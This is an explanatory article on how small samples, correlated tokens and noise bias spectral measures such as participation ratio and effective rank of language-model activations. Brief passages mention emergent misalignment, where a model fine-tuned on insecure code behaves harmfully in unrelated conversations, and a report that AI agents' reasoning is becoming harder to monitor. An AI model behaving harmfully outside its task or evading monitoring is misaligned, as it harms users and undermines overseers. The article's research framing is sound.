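# Finite-sample pitfalls in spectral measures of model representations

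## What are spectral measures of model representations, and why monitor them?

A spectral measure is a single number that summarises how evenly a neural network's internal activity spreads over the directions available to it. When a language model reads a text, each layer represents every token (a word or a piece of one) in its context as a long list of numbers, called an activation vector. Over many texts, these vectors may fill their space fairly evenly or concentrate along a few directions, and a spectral measure quantifies this spread. The best known are the participation ratio and several quantities called "effective rank".

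Researchers use these measures to describe what training does to a model, as in "fine-tuning compressed the representations", and to watch for damage during a run. Both uses depend on comparing values, and these comparisons are easy to get wrong. Small samples bias the measures, noise and a few extreme values distort them, and two measures can move in opposite directions on the same data.

### From activations to a spectrum

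An activation matrix holds the activation vectors recorded at one layer as a model processes a set of texts. It has n rows, one per vector, and d columns, one for each number in a vector. Researchers choose what each row represents. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses only the final token of each text, so each row represents a whole text. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) uses a row for every token, so 256 short sequences yield about 31,000 rows for a model with d = 1,024.

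With d = 2 one can draw the matrix: each row is a point on a sheet of paper, and the rows together make a cloud. Say the cloud is a long ellipse, tilted at 45 degrees and sitting some way from the origin. Centring subtracts the average vector from every row, which slides the cloud onto the origin and leaves its shape alone. The covariance matrix then records the shape:

$$C = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_i-\bar{x})^{\top}$$

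The diagonal of the covariance matrix C holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries show how much each pair of coordinates varies together. If two coordinates each have variance 5 and their covariance is 4, the cloud of points is long and thin, which the variances alone don't show. The eigenvectors of C point along the cloud's long and short axes. The eigenvalues are the variances along those axes, here 5 + 4 = 9 along the long axis and 5 − 4 = 1 along the short one, and they add up to 10, as the original variances do. The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues sorted from largest to smallest, and a layer with 1,024 dimensions has 1,024 of them.

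Rotating the cloud doesn't change its eigenvalues, so two models can have identical spectra while representing quite different things. The activation matrix also has singular values, which for centred data are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. The cloud's eigenvalues are in a ratio of 9 to 1, so its singular values are in a ratio of 3 to 1.

### Five ways to count dimensions

The ordinary rank of a matrix counts the directions with nonzero variance. It is 2 for the cloud above, and it would still be 2 if the ellipse were extremely thin. Rounding error alone can change it. Every measure below replaces this count with a quantity that is less sensitive to small changes.

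The **participation ratio** (PR) divides the squared sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their squares:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the PR is exactly D. Adding one tiny eigenvalue raises the rank to D + 1 but barely changes the PR, which is why *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) calls the PR a softer count. The formula comes from physics, where it measures how localised a wave is in a disordered material. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) recommends it for avoiding an arbitrary variance cutoff. Neuroscientists had adopted it earlier, and *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (2015) applies it to the firing rates of neurons in alert rats. For the cloud, the PR is 100/82,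 or about 1.2.

The **entropy effective rank** treats the spectrum as a probability distribution. One divides each eigenvalue by the total, takes the Shannon entropy of the resulting shares, and exponentiates:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

The idea goes back to signal processing. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, wanted a version of rank that varies smoothly, so that a numerical optimiser could push it down. They defined it on the singular values of any matrix, and that generality has caused a good deal of confusion since. Feed the formula a covariance matrix, whose singular values are its eigenvalues, and the result is the entropy effective rank. Feed it the activation matrix itself and the result is a different number, **RankMe**:

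$$\mathrm{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proposed this measure in *RankMe* for judging vision models, adding a constant of about 10⁻⁷ to each share for numerical stability. They do not centre the data, so when the data lie far from the origin, the mean vector adds an extra, possibly very large, direction. Wang points out that language models' activations tend to have large means. Li and colleagues compute the eigenvalue version but also call it RankMe, so their values and Garrido and colleagues' are different statistics, which differ by a factor of more than a hundred on some layers.

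The **threshold rank** is the number of leading directions needed to reach a fixed share of the variance, usually 95%:

$$k_{95} = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i \ge 0.95\sum_i\lambda_i\Big\}$$

This practice is common in principal component analysis, the standard technique for reducing data to its main directions. *Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020), a tutorial for psychologists, lists the 80% and 90% versions among simple and often arbitrary rules of thumb.

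The **stable rank** is the total variance over the largest eigenvalue:

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\lambda_1}$$

Rudelson and Vershynin introduced stable rank in *Sampling from Large Matrices*, under the name "numerical rank", while working out how few rows of a large matrix one can sample and still approximate the whole. They wrote it as a ratio of two squared matrix norms, which equals the definition above when the matrix is a centred activation matrix. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, note that some authors also call this quantity "effective rank", so that name is now used for three different formulas.

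Another summary is the power-law exponent α, defined by λ_i ∝ i^(−α), where λ_i is the i-th largest eigenvalue. A larger α means the eigenvalues fall more steeply with rank.

### One spectrum, five answers

For example, the eigenvalues 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1 sum to 14, so the stable rank is 14/10 = 1.4. Their squares sum to 104, so the PR is 196/104, about 1.9. Their shares of the total are 0.71 and four times 0.07, and the exponential of the entropy of these shares is 2.7. RankMe, on centred data, uses the square roots of the eigenvalues, 3.16 and four 1s, which reduces the dominant direction's share to 0.44 and gives 4.3. The first four directions hold 93% of the variance, so the 95% threshold rank is 5. It would be 4 with a 90% cutoff and 3 with an 80% cutoff.

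None of these answers is wrong. They differ in how much a small eigenvalue counts, and Del Giudice shows that three of them belong to one family:

$$N_q = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

Here p_i is again each eigenvalue's share of the total. Letting q approach 1 gives the entropy effective rank, q = 2 gives the PR, and letting q go to infinity gives the stable rank. The higher q is, the less the small eigenvalues matter. Ecologists have long used the same family to express the diversity of a habitat as an "effective number of species". A wood with ten oaks and one tree each of four other species has five species, but its effective number is lower because most of the trees are oaks. Del Giudice recommends the entropy version for general use and the PR for a cautious lower figure. He finds the stable rank too insensitive for most purposes, since it depends only on the total and the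 top eigenvalue.

RankMe is not part of the family because it takes square roots of the eigenvalues before forming the shares. On centred data it is never lower than the entropy effective rank, so the order for any one spectrum, from lowest to highest, is stable rank, PR, entropy effective rank and RankMe. The threshold rank has no fixed place in that order. It is the highest of the five for the spectrum above, but for a spectrum with one eigenvalue of 100 and fifty of 0.1, it is 1 while RankMe is about 21.

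The disagreement would be harmless if the measures at least rose and fell together. They need not, as two altered spectra show.

| Measure | 10, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7, 7, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| Participation ratio | 1.9 | 2 | 4 |
| Entropy effective rank | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| RankMe (centred) | 4.3 | 2 | 4 |
| 95% threshold rank | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose training changes the spectrum from 10, 1, 1, 1, 1 to 7, 7, 0, 0, 0, leaving the total variance unchanged. The stable rank and the PR rise, while the other three measures fall, RankMe by more than half. A paper could report expansion or collapse depending on which measures it used, so "the rank fell" is ambiguous unless the paper names the measure.

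The last column shows what remains after deleting the dominant direction. The stable rank has nearly tripled, even though the data have lost a dimension. Ipsen and Saibaba give a general example of stable rank rising after a deletion, which ordinary rank never does. A rising stable rank or PR may therefore mean only that one large direction has shrunk, while the others have stayed the same.

### Why people watch these numbers

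The practice comes from self-supervised learning in computer vision, where a network learns from unlabelled images, typically by giving similar representations to altered copies of the same image. The training loss in these systems is a poor guide to quality. One known failure is dimensional collapse, where the representations shrink into a few directions, and researchers came to treat a falling rank as a sign of it.

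Garrido and colleagues applied this reading to 110 models, trained with five methods and tested on eleven datasets. Within a given method, a higher RankMe usually came with better classification, and choosing training settings by RankMe worked almost as well as choosing them by labelled test scores. Their motivation came partly from Cover's theorem, under which a linear classifier separates its training examples more easily when its inputs span more dimensions. However, they found that a high rank was necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and they advised against using RankMe to compare models trained by different methods.

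The appeal of spectral measures for language models is mostly practical. The model already produces activations when it processes text, and the measures take little compute, so one can repeat them at every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training) before running any slower evaluation. Wang describes practitioners who also treat a falling rank as a warning sign, as in vision, though the evidence for this in language models is mixed. Not needing labels is less of an advantage than in vision, because prediction loss on held-out text uses the next token as its target and so needs no labels either. Beyond the loss, the spectrum can describe how the representations have changed shape.

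Spectral measures are also of interest for safety. Chun and colleagues note that linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, can distinguish harmful from harmless content, and they see each layer's dimensionality as useful context for such work. Developers also monitor AI agents by reading the reasoning text the agents write, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make such systems monitorable are weakening.

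### Training stages and null models

Most spectral claims about language models compare a model before and after some stage of training. A base model comes from pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Later stages are called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on instructions paired with good responses. Preference training uses pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. In its common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns to favour the preferred response over the rejected one more strongly than a frozen reference copy does. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model produces its own answers and a program checks them, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with a known answer or running tests on code.

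Training can adjust all of a model's weights or use a LoRA adapter. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and learns an addition to some of the weight matrices, built as the product of two thin matrices. The addition has low rank by design, whatever the training data, but this does not determine the rank of the activations. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data, such as code with hidden security holes, starts to behave harmfully in conversations unrelated to code.

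Suppose a model's entropy effective rank falls from 192 to 175 after fine-tuning on harmful data. Attributing the drop to the harmful content requires a null model, a stated account of how the measure would behave if the claimed effect were absent. For a claim about harmful content, the natural choice is a matched benign fine-tune, a run with the same amount and format of data and the same number of steps, but harmless content.

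Wang measured these two figures in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, before and after 1,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly, a public collection of harmless everyday instructions and answers. Three runs with different random seeds ended at 174.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6. A drop of 17 is therefore normal for healthy fine-tuning in this set-up. A harmful run that also ended near 175 would be indistinguishable from a harmless one by this measure, while a run that ended at 150 would need an explanation.

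## How does a small sample distort participation ratio and effective rank?

Wang's figures of 192 and 175 describe a sample of about 31,000 activation vectors. The true spectrum would cover every text the model might process, so researchers have to estimate it from a sample, sometimes of only a few hundred vectors. At that size, a naive estimate can depend more on the number of vectors than on the model. Sampling makes a spectrum look more uneven than it is, so the PR and the effective rank tend to come out too low, and the shortfall is largest when the true dimension is highest.

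### Equal eigenvalues that look unequal

If we draw ten points from a round two-dimensional cloud whose true eigenvalues are both 1, the points will by chance stretch a little further in one direction than in the other. The first principal direction is defined as the direction of greatest sample variance, so it lies along that stretch, and the two sample eigenvalues might come out as 1.4 and 0.6.

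In a thousand dimensions, chance has many more directions to work with. The mathematicians Marchenko and Pastur described the result in 1967. If all d true eigenvalues equal 1 and the n rows are independent, then for large n and d the sample eigenvalues spread over the interval between

$$\lambda_{\pm} = \left(1 \pm \sqrt{d/n}\right)^2$$

with density

$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda_-)}}{2\pi (d/n)\,\lambda}$$

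When d exceeds n, there are too few samples to span the space, so a fraction 1 − n/d of the eigenvalues is exactly zero. *Quantifying the failure of symmetry learning in linear diffusion models* (2026) includes this case in its statement of the law.

For d = 1,024 and n = 10,000, √(d/n) is 0.32, and sample eigenvalues that should all be 1 range from 0.46 to 1.74. Someone who didn't know the Marchenko–Pastur law could easily mistake this spread for a real hierarchy of strong and weak directions. With 100 prompts and a layer of 4,096 neurons, 100 eigenvalues lie between about 29 and 55, and the other 3,996 are zero. The eigenvalues still average 1 in both cases.

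This spread depends on the ratio of d to n. In *Cleaning large correlation matrices*, Bun, Bouchaud and Potters (2016) explain that the sample eigenvalues converge on the true ones if d stays fixed while n grows, but that the errors persist however large n becomes if d and n grow together. Their main application is finance, where ten years of daily returns on 500 stocks still leave d/n at 0.2, enough to spread the sample eigenvalues from 0.31 to 2.09 when the true ones are all equal. They also note that the result holds for a very broad range of data, not just Gaussian rows.

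The round cloud gives a first idea of how much each measure suffers. In 1,024 dimensions, every entry in this table should be 1,024.

| Rows (n) | Stable rank | Participation ratio | Entropy effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 256 | 512 | 621 |
| 2,048 | 351 | 683 | 797 |
| 10,000 | 588 | 929 | 973 |
| 100,000 | 844 | 1,014 | 1,019 |

The stable rank is distorted the most because it divides by the largest sample eigenvalue, which sampling noise inflates more than any other. The other two columns follow from formulas derived below.

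### Where the bias in the PR comes from

The bias of the PR takes only a few lines to derive. Let x₁ to xₙ be independent rows with mean zero, and suppose that every row has the same squared length T. T is then also the total variance, the sum of the true eigenvalues. The sample second-moment matrix is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^{\top}$$

The PR depends on the sum of this matrix's eigenvalues, tr S, and the sum of their squares, tr S². The trace tr S is the average squared length of the rows, so it equals T exactly and the PR's numerator has no bias.

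The second works out as an average over all pairs of rows:

$$\operatorname{tr} S^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (x_i\cdot x_j)^2$$

There are n(n − 1) pairs of different rows. Since the rows are independent, each such pair contributes tr C² on average, where C is the true covariance matrix, and this is the quantity the PR should have in its denominator. The remaining n terms pair a row with itself, and each of those contributes T². Hence

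$$\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{tr} S^2\right] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\operatorname{tr} C^2 + \frac{T^2}{n}$$

Dividing by T² turns the left side into the expected value of 1/PR for the sample, and tr C²/T² into 1/PR for the true spectrum:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{naive}}}\right] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}} + \frac{1}{n} \approx \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}} + \frac{1}{n}$$

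All of the bias comes from comparing rows with themselves. The overlap between two different rows carries information about the spectrum, because their dot product is large only if they lie along the same directions, but a row overlaps perfectly with itself whatever the spectrum. Chun and colleagues also trace the bias to these self-comparisons, where a row index repeats, and their corrected estimator leaves them out. Centring on the sample's own average has roughly the same effect as losing one more row. Rows of very unequal length make the bias larger, because the longest rows dominate the self-comparisons.

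It is often handier to turn the formula over:

$$\mathrm{PR}_{\text{naive}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{PR}\cdot n}{\mathrm{PR}+n}$$

For the round cloud, the true PR is d, which gives a naive PR of dn/(d + n), shown in the third column of the table. The naive PR is always less than both n and the true PR.

### The term for sampled neurons

The law as Chun and colleagues state it has one more term. With m for the number of sampled neurons, it reads

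$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{naive}}}\right] \approx \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}} + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}$$

They liken the formula to the rule for electrical resistors in parallel. The formula assumes that the rows all have the same norm, that the columns do too, and that PR, n and m are large. The extra term comes from neuroscience, where an experimenter records a small subset of the neurons in a brain region but wants the dimensionality of the whole population. The columns are then a sample, like the rows, and each recorded neuron overlaps perfectly with itself, so the argument above applies to the columns too.

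An analysis that uses every neuron in a layer does not sample the columns. Its target is the PR of the full d-by-d covariance matrix, and the derivation for rows produced no 1/m term, so subtracting one would introduce an error. For the round cloud in 1,024 dimensions, subtracting 1/n from the naive 1/PR leaves the correct value, 1/1,024. Subtracting another 1/1,024 for the columns would leave zero, which implies an infinite dimension.

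Chun and colleagues checked this on Llama 3, using a translation dataset with 483 sentences in each of nine languages. They recorded the activations of all 4,096 neurons at each sentence's last token and varied the number of sentences. Correcting for rows alone did as well as correcting for both rows and columns, while correcting for columns alone did no better than the naive estimate. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48, the naive estimate fell well below the corrected one. The curve across layers kept its overall shape but lost its finer features.

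The neuron term matters again if a researcher saves disk space by storing a random subset of neurons. With 256 neurons, the law predicts a measured PR of about 112 when the true PR is 200, however many prompts the researcher adds.

### What the bias does to comparisons

| True PR | n = 100 | n = 300 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33 | 43 | 48 | 50 |
| 200 | 67 | 120 | 167 | 196 |
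| 400 | 80 | 171 | 286 | 385 |

If the true participation ratio (PR) is 200, the naive estimate is about 67 with 100 rows, 167 with 1,000 and 196 with 10,000. With n rows, the naive estimate is too low by a fraction PR/(PR + n) of the true value, so keeping the error below 5% takes about 19 times as many rows as the PR itself, or 3,800 in this example. The formula doesn't depend on the width of the layer, so a layer of 4,096 neurons with a PR of 20 needs only about 380 rows for the same accuracy. This is one advantage of the PR over measures that give more weight to small eigenvalues.

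Suppose that training doubles a model's true PR from 200 to 400, and a researcher measures it before and after training with the same 100 prompts. The measured values are 67 and 80. Their order is correct, as it usually is with equal n, but the measured rise is only 20%, which ordinary variation between prompt sets could hide. Around a true PR of 200, a 10% change appears as a change of about 3%. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a paper on reading and editing transformers directly, reports the same pattern across training runs with different random seeds, with sampling lowering the PR most for the seeds whose true value is highest.

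A change in n alone can cause the opposite error. If someone measures a model with 100 prompts and later with 300, its PR appears to rise from 67 to 120. Sample sizes can also differ by accident, for example if a filter drops unusable responses from one model but not from another.

### Entropy effective rank

The entropy effective rank has no derivation this short, but physicists have solved the case of a flat spectrum. In 1993 Don Page asked how much entropy one part of a random quantum system has on average. The matrix that describes the part has the same structure as a sample covariance matrix of pure noise, with eigenvalues that sum to one, so its entropy is the very quantity that the effective rank exponentiates. Page worked out small cases by computer and conjectured a general formula, which several physicists then proved. Sen, in *Average Entropy of a Subsystem*, states it for n at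 least as large as d. With H for the entropy,

$$\mathbb{E}[H] = \sum_{k=n+1}^{dn}\frac{1}{k} - \frac{d-1}{2n} \approx \ln d - \frac{d}{2n}$$

The exponential of the right-hand side is d·exp(−d/2n), the last column of the table for the round cloud.

Page's exact formula is for complex numbers and activations are real, but this makes no difference for large matrices because the Marchenko–Pastur law covers both. *Exact analytical relation between the entropies and the dominant eigenvalue* (2022) derives the approximate entropy, ln d − d/(2n), directly from that law. If n is smaller than d, n and d swap places in the formula, and the measured effective rank is about n·exp(−n/(2d)). For 100 prompts and 4,096 directions of equal variance, that is about 99.

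On a flat spectrum with many rows, the entropy effective rank loses a fraction of about d/2n, half of what the PR loses. This fraction can't be used as a general correction. *The Geometry of Saturation* (Gupta, 2026), a paper on classifying images from a handful of labelled examples, explains that the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n but its size depends on the whole spectrum, so two spectra with the same effective rank can have different biases. The PR avoids this problem because the sum of squared eigenvalues reduces to dot products between pairs of rows. The logarithms of the eigenvalues in the entropy don't reduce in that way, and how far sampling shifts each eigenvalue depends on its distance from all the others.

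Two spectra with the same entropy effective rank of 100 can give very different estimates from 1,000 rows. The first has 100 equal eigenvalues, and its estimate is 95. The second has half its variance in one direction and the other half spread equally over 2,500 directions, so its effective rank is 2 × √2,500, or 100. However, 1,000 rows cannot span 2,500 directions. The estimate for the small directions alone is 1,000·exp(−0.2), or 819, and the estimate for the whole spectrum is 2 × √819, or about 57. A constant correction that fixed the first estimate would leave the second far too low.

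The PR of the second spectrum is about 4, and 1,000 rows are enough to estimate it almost perfectly. So the PR is more biased than effective rank on a flat spectrum, but much less biased on one with a dominant direction and a long tail. RankMe is more susceptible to small-sample bias from the tail than either measure, because it takes square roots of the eigenvalues and so gives the tail more weight.

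### Threshold rank and its ceiling

Centred data from n rows span at most n − 1 directions, because the rows sum to zero and any one of them can be computed from the rest. No threshold rank can exceed n − 1, and the limit for the 95% threshold is slightly lower. The largest k of the n − 1 eigenvalues always hold at least k/(n − 1) of the variance, so at most 95% of the eigenvalues are needed to reach 95% of the variance. With 200 rows, the 95% threshold rank cannot exceed 190. For the long-tailed spectrum above, the true value is 2,251, but the estimate from 1,000 rows can be no more than about 900.

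A value below the ceiling may still be a product of the sample. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) computes 95% threshold ranks for gradients instead of activations, and the same limits apply. With 200 samples each, three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters gave ranks of about 96, 100 and 107, well under the ceiling of 190. Because the leading 128 directions were not stable between two halves of the sample, the paper does not treat these ranks as properties of the models, which seems right.

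Varying n is a better check. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) recomputed a related rank measure with 50, 100 and 200 samples and found that it levelled off at less than a quarter of the largest possible value. This is reasonable evidence that sample size did not determine the result. For comparison, the estimate for a true PR of 50 would keep rising across those three sizes, from 25 to 33 to 40.

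The same paper points out a problem with the bootstrap, the usual way of computing error bars. The bootstrap repeatedly draws n rows from the sample with replacement and recomputes the measure each time. Each draw contains only about 63% of the distinct rows, so ranks come out lower than in the full sample. For the PR, the size of this effect can be calculated by applying the bias formula twice, because the sample now serves as the population. With a true PR of 200 and 100 rows, the naive estimate is 67 and the bootstrap values centre on 40. An error bar drawn around those values could exclude both the original estimate and the true PR.

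### Tokens from one text are not independent

In all these formulas, n is the number of independent rows. Using every token of every text easily gives many rows, but neighbouring tokens share a topic, a style and often a sentence, so their activations are similar. In the derivation for the PR, a row paired with itself contributed T² and a row paired with an unrelated one contributed tr C². A pair of tokens from the same passage contributes an amount between these two, which adds to the bias.

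Burda, Jurkiewicz and Wacław, in *Eigenvalue density of empirical covariance matrix for correlated samples*, worked out the consequence for the whole spectrum. Let A be the n-by-n matrix of correlations between rows. As long as d/n is small, the sample spectrum looks like one from a smaller number of independent rows:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\operatorname{tr} A)^2}{\operatorname{tr} A^2}$$

The effective sample size, n_eff, is the participation ratio of the correlation matrix between rows. If the correlation decays exponentially, by a factor of e every ten rows, n_eff is about n/10. The paper's example uses 18 Polish stocks over 255 trading days. If the days were correlated this way, the spectrum would resemble one from about a tenth as many independent days.

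For texts of L tokens each, with c(h) for the correlation between activations h tokens apart, the formula becomes

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1+2\sum_{h=1}^{L-1}\left(1-\frac{h}{L}\right)c(h)^2}$$

The correlations are squared because a covariance matrix consists of products of activations, as *Fundamental Limits of Stability Inference in High-Dimensional Complex Systems* (2026) derives for time series. The more familiar formula for the error of an average uses c(h) unsquared. In the exponential example it would give n/20, which is too low for a covariance matrix.

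Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) define a suitable c(h) in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*. They subtract the mean activation, scale the vectors so that their average squared length is 1, and average the dot product between activations h tokens apart over many texts. Without the subtraction, every pair of tokens would look alike because they all share the mean. A single c(h) is only a rough average if the pattern changes between the start and end of a text, so this is worth checking. *Priors in Time* (2025) does so with a heatmap of cosine similarities, with lags of 5 to 20 tokens on one axis and position in the text on the other.

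A set about the size of Wang's, with 256 texts of 121 tokens, has roughly 31,000 rows. The exponential correlation above would reduce it to about 3,200 effective rows. A weak correlation that never decays can reduce n_eff as much as a strong one that decays. If c(h) stays at 0.1 throughout each text, n_eff is about 14,000, and if it stays at 0.3, n_eff is about 2,600. At a constant 0.1, a text of any length is equivalent to at most 100 independent rows, so beyond a few hundred tokens, adding texts helps far more than lengthening them. If the texts are independent of one another, n_eff lies between the number of texts and the number of tokens.

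Cagnetta and Acevedo find that correlations decay slowly in real models. In Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, run on a large public collection of text, the correlations have long tails that grow with depth. The same tokens therefore give fewer effective rows in a deep layer than in a shallow one, which may explain part of any drop in naive PR with depth. Fine-tuning could have a similar effect if it changed how long information persists along a text, so it is safest to estimate n_eff separately for each layer and each model.

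Li et al. and Chun et al. avoid the problem by using only the last token of each text. This leaves far fewer rows, which are independent only if the texts are. Two hundred prompts written from one template can still be equivalent to far fewer than two hundred independent samples.

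## What does noise do to the spectrum, and when is an eigenvalue real signal?

With enough independent rows, a naive estimate converges to its value for the whole population of texts the sample came from. That value can still be wrong, because the population may contain variation unrelated to the researcher's question, and extra rows don't remove this noise.

Given the same tokens twice, a trained model produces the same activations, apart from rounding, so what counts as noise depends on what the researcher wants to measure. In a study of how a model represents a hundred factual questions, variation due to the wording of each question is noise, though it would be the signal in a study of sensitivity to wording. In a study of single words, variation due to the surrounding context is noise. If the researcher records activations while the model writes a response, the random choice of tokens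 adds more noise, because a second run would continue differently. Averaging over k independent wordings, contexts or responses divides the noise variance by k, so averaging over four contexts still leaves a quarter of it.

### A constant added to every eigenvalue

The simplest kind of noise is independent of the signal and has the same variance σ² in every direction. Variances of independent quantities add, so each eigenvalue λ_i becomes λ_i + σ², including those that were zero. If f is the noise's share of the total variance, putting the new eigenvalues into the definition of the PR gives

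$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{noisy}}} = \frac{(1-f)^2}{\mathrm{PR}} + \frac{1-(1-f)^2}{d}$$

This is a weighted average of 1/PR and 1/d. As the noise grows, the measured PR moves from its true value towards d.

A little noise in each direction can greatly inflate the PR. Suppose that 50 of 1,024 directions have variance 1 and the rest have none, so the true PR is 50. Adding noise with variance 0.05 in each direction raises the PR to 178. The noise is small compared with the signal in any of the 50 directions, but its total variance over all 1,024 is 51.2, slightly more than the signal's. Measures that give more weight to small eigenvalues rise further. The entropy effective rank goes from 50 to 417, and the 95% threshold rank goes from 48 to 923.

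In *Anchoring the Eigengap*, a paper on classifying brain scans, Dhinagar, Chhatbar and colleagues (2026) warn that the 95% threshold rank counts noise along with signal and can be inflated when data are scarce. Noise causes the inflation, since scarcity alone lowers a threshold rank. With 300 rows, the rank in this example couldn't exceed 285, which is far below 923 but far above 48.

The PR is subject to the same two opposing errors. Sampling would reduce the noisy value of 178 to about 151 with 1,000 rows and 112 with 300. With 70 rows it would be 50, which is correct only because the errors cancel, and collecting more data would move the estimate away from the truth. An estimate that levels off as n grows is therefore free of sampling bias but may still be affected by noise. One can check for noise by including more contexts in each average and seeing whether the PR falls.

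Real noise is rarely equal in every direction, and concentrated noise can lower the PR instead. For example, if a formatting detail varies between prompts and adds a variance of 50 along one of the 50 signal directions, the PR drops from 50 to 3.8.

An appendix to *Through the Looking Glass* describes a case where both biases act at once. The experiment places each candidate word at the same position in multiple texts and averages its activations across texts at each layer, which gives one row per word. Each average retains some noise from the particular texts. The models are eight training runs of a GPT-2-sized network that differ only in their random seed. The variance of a word's activations across texts differs between these runs by a factor of about 700. In the example above, noise 700 times weaker would leave the PR at 50, so two models with the same true PR could have measured PRs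 of 178 and 50.

The appendix also explains why this noise can bias results toward a researcher's hypothesis. In better models, context tends to change a word's representation more, so the noise inflates their PR more. The five runs that trained successfully had a PR of 98 to 107 in their early layers, and the three that failed had 30 to 46. Comparing averages from two separate halves of the texts, which cancels the noise, changed every value by less than one, so this noise does not explain the gap. Both halves used the same words, however, so the comparison did not remove any bias from the limited number of words. That bias shrinks differences, so the true gap may be larger than measured.

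### When a direction emerges from the noise

Noise also makes individual eigenvalues hard to interpret. A sample eigenvalue 33 times the noise variance, even if it is the largest, could reflect a real direction or only noise. The standard way to tell is to use the spiked covariance model, in which every direction has variance 1 except for a few "spikes" with larger variance. Let ℓ be the total variance along a spike, including noise, and let c = d/n.

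Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved that the largest sample eigenvalue separates from the noise only if some direction has

$$\ell > 1+\sqrt{c}$$

Below this threshold, the largest eigenvalue sits at the upper edge of the Marchenko–Pastur law, (1 + √c)², as it would if the direction did not exist. Their proof covers complex Gaussian data with at least as many rows as columns, and they conjectured the same threshold for real data. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) reviews later results that extend the threshold to real data and to any fixed ratio of d to n, including d much larger than n.

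Baik and his co-authors wrote that the threshold came out of the details of their computation and that they had no intuitive reason for it. One can see where it comes from by asking where a spike would appear. For large n and d, a sample eigenvalue λ outside the noise must satisfy

$$\lambda = \ell\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\sum_k\frac{\mu_k}{\lambda-\mu_k}\right)$$

where the μ_k are the sample eigenvalues of the pure-noise directions. The sum is there because, with a limited number of rows, the data along the true direction correlate by chance with the data along thousands of noise directions. These accidental correlations add variance, and they add most when λ is close to the noise eigenvalues. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law the solution is

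$$\lambda = \ell\left(1+\frac{c}{\ell-1}\right)$$

At the edge of the noise, the bracket in the first equation equals 1 + √c, so the weakest spike that can reach the edge has variance (1 + √c)²/(1 + √c) = 1 + √c.

An eigenvalue above the edge still leaves the question of how well its eigenvector matches the true direction. The squared cosine of the angle between them tends to

$$\cos^2 = \frac{1-c/(\ell-1)^2}{1+c/(\ell-1)}$$

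For a layer with d = 4,096 and a direction with ten times the noise variance, the formulas give:

| Rows (n) | Threshold for ℓ | Noise edge | Where ℓ = 10 appears | Squared cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.05 | 101 | hidden in the noise | 0 |
| 200 | 5.5 | 30.5 | 32.8 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 9.1 | 14.6 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 10.5 | 0.95 |

With 200 prompts, the direction is barely detectable. Its eigenvalue of 32.8 is more than three times the true variance and exceeds the edge by only 2.2, about two and a half times the eigenvalue's standard deviation across samples. The squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is 0.23, an angle of 61 degrees, so the estimate is mostly noise. The variance of new prompts along it would be about 1 + 9 × 0.23, or 3.1, a tenth of what the original sample suggested. The eigenvalue does reflect a real signal, but anyone who interpreted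 or steered the model along its eigenvector would mostly be using noise specific to these 200 prompts.

In practice, detection also needs a margin above the theoretical threshold. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Spectrum Is Not Enough*, planted one direction in synthetic noise with d/n = 0.191. In theory, the direction becomes visible when its variance exceeds the noise variance by 44%. With the margin, they flagged it only when the excess was nearly 100%.

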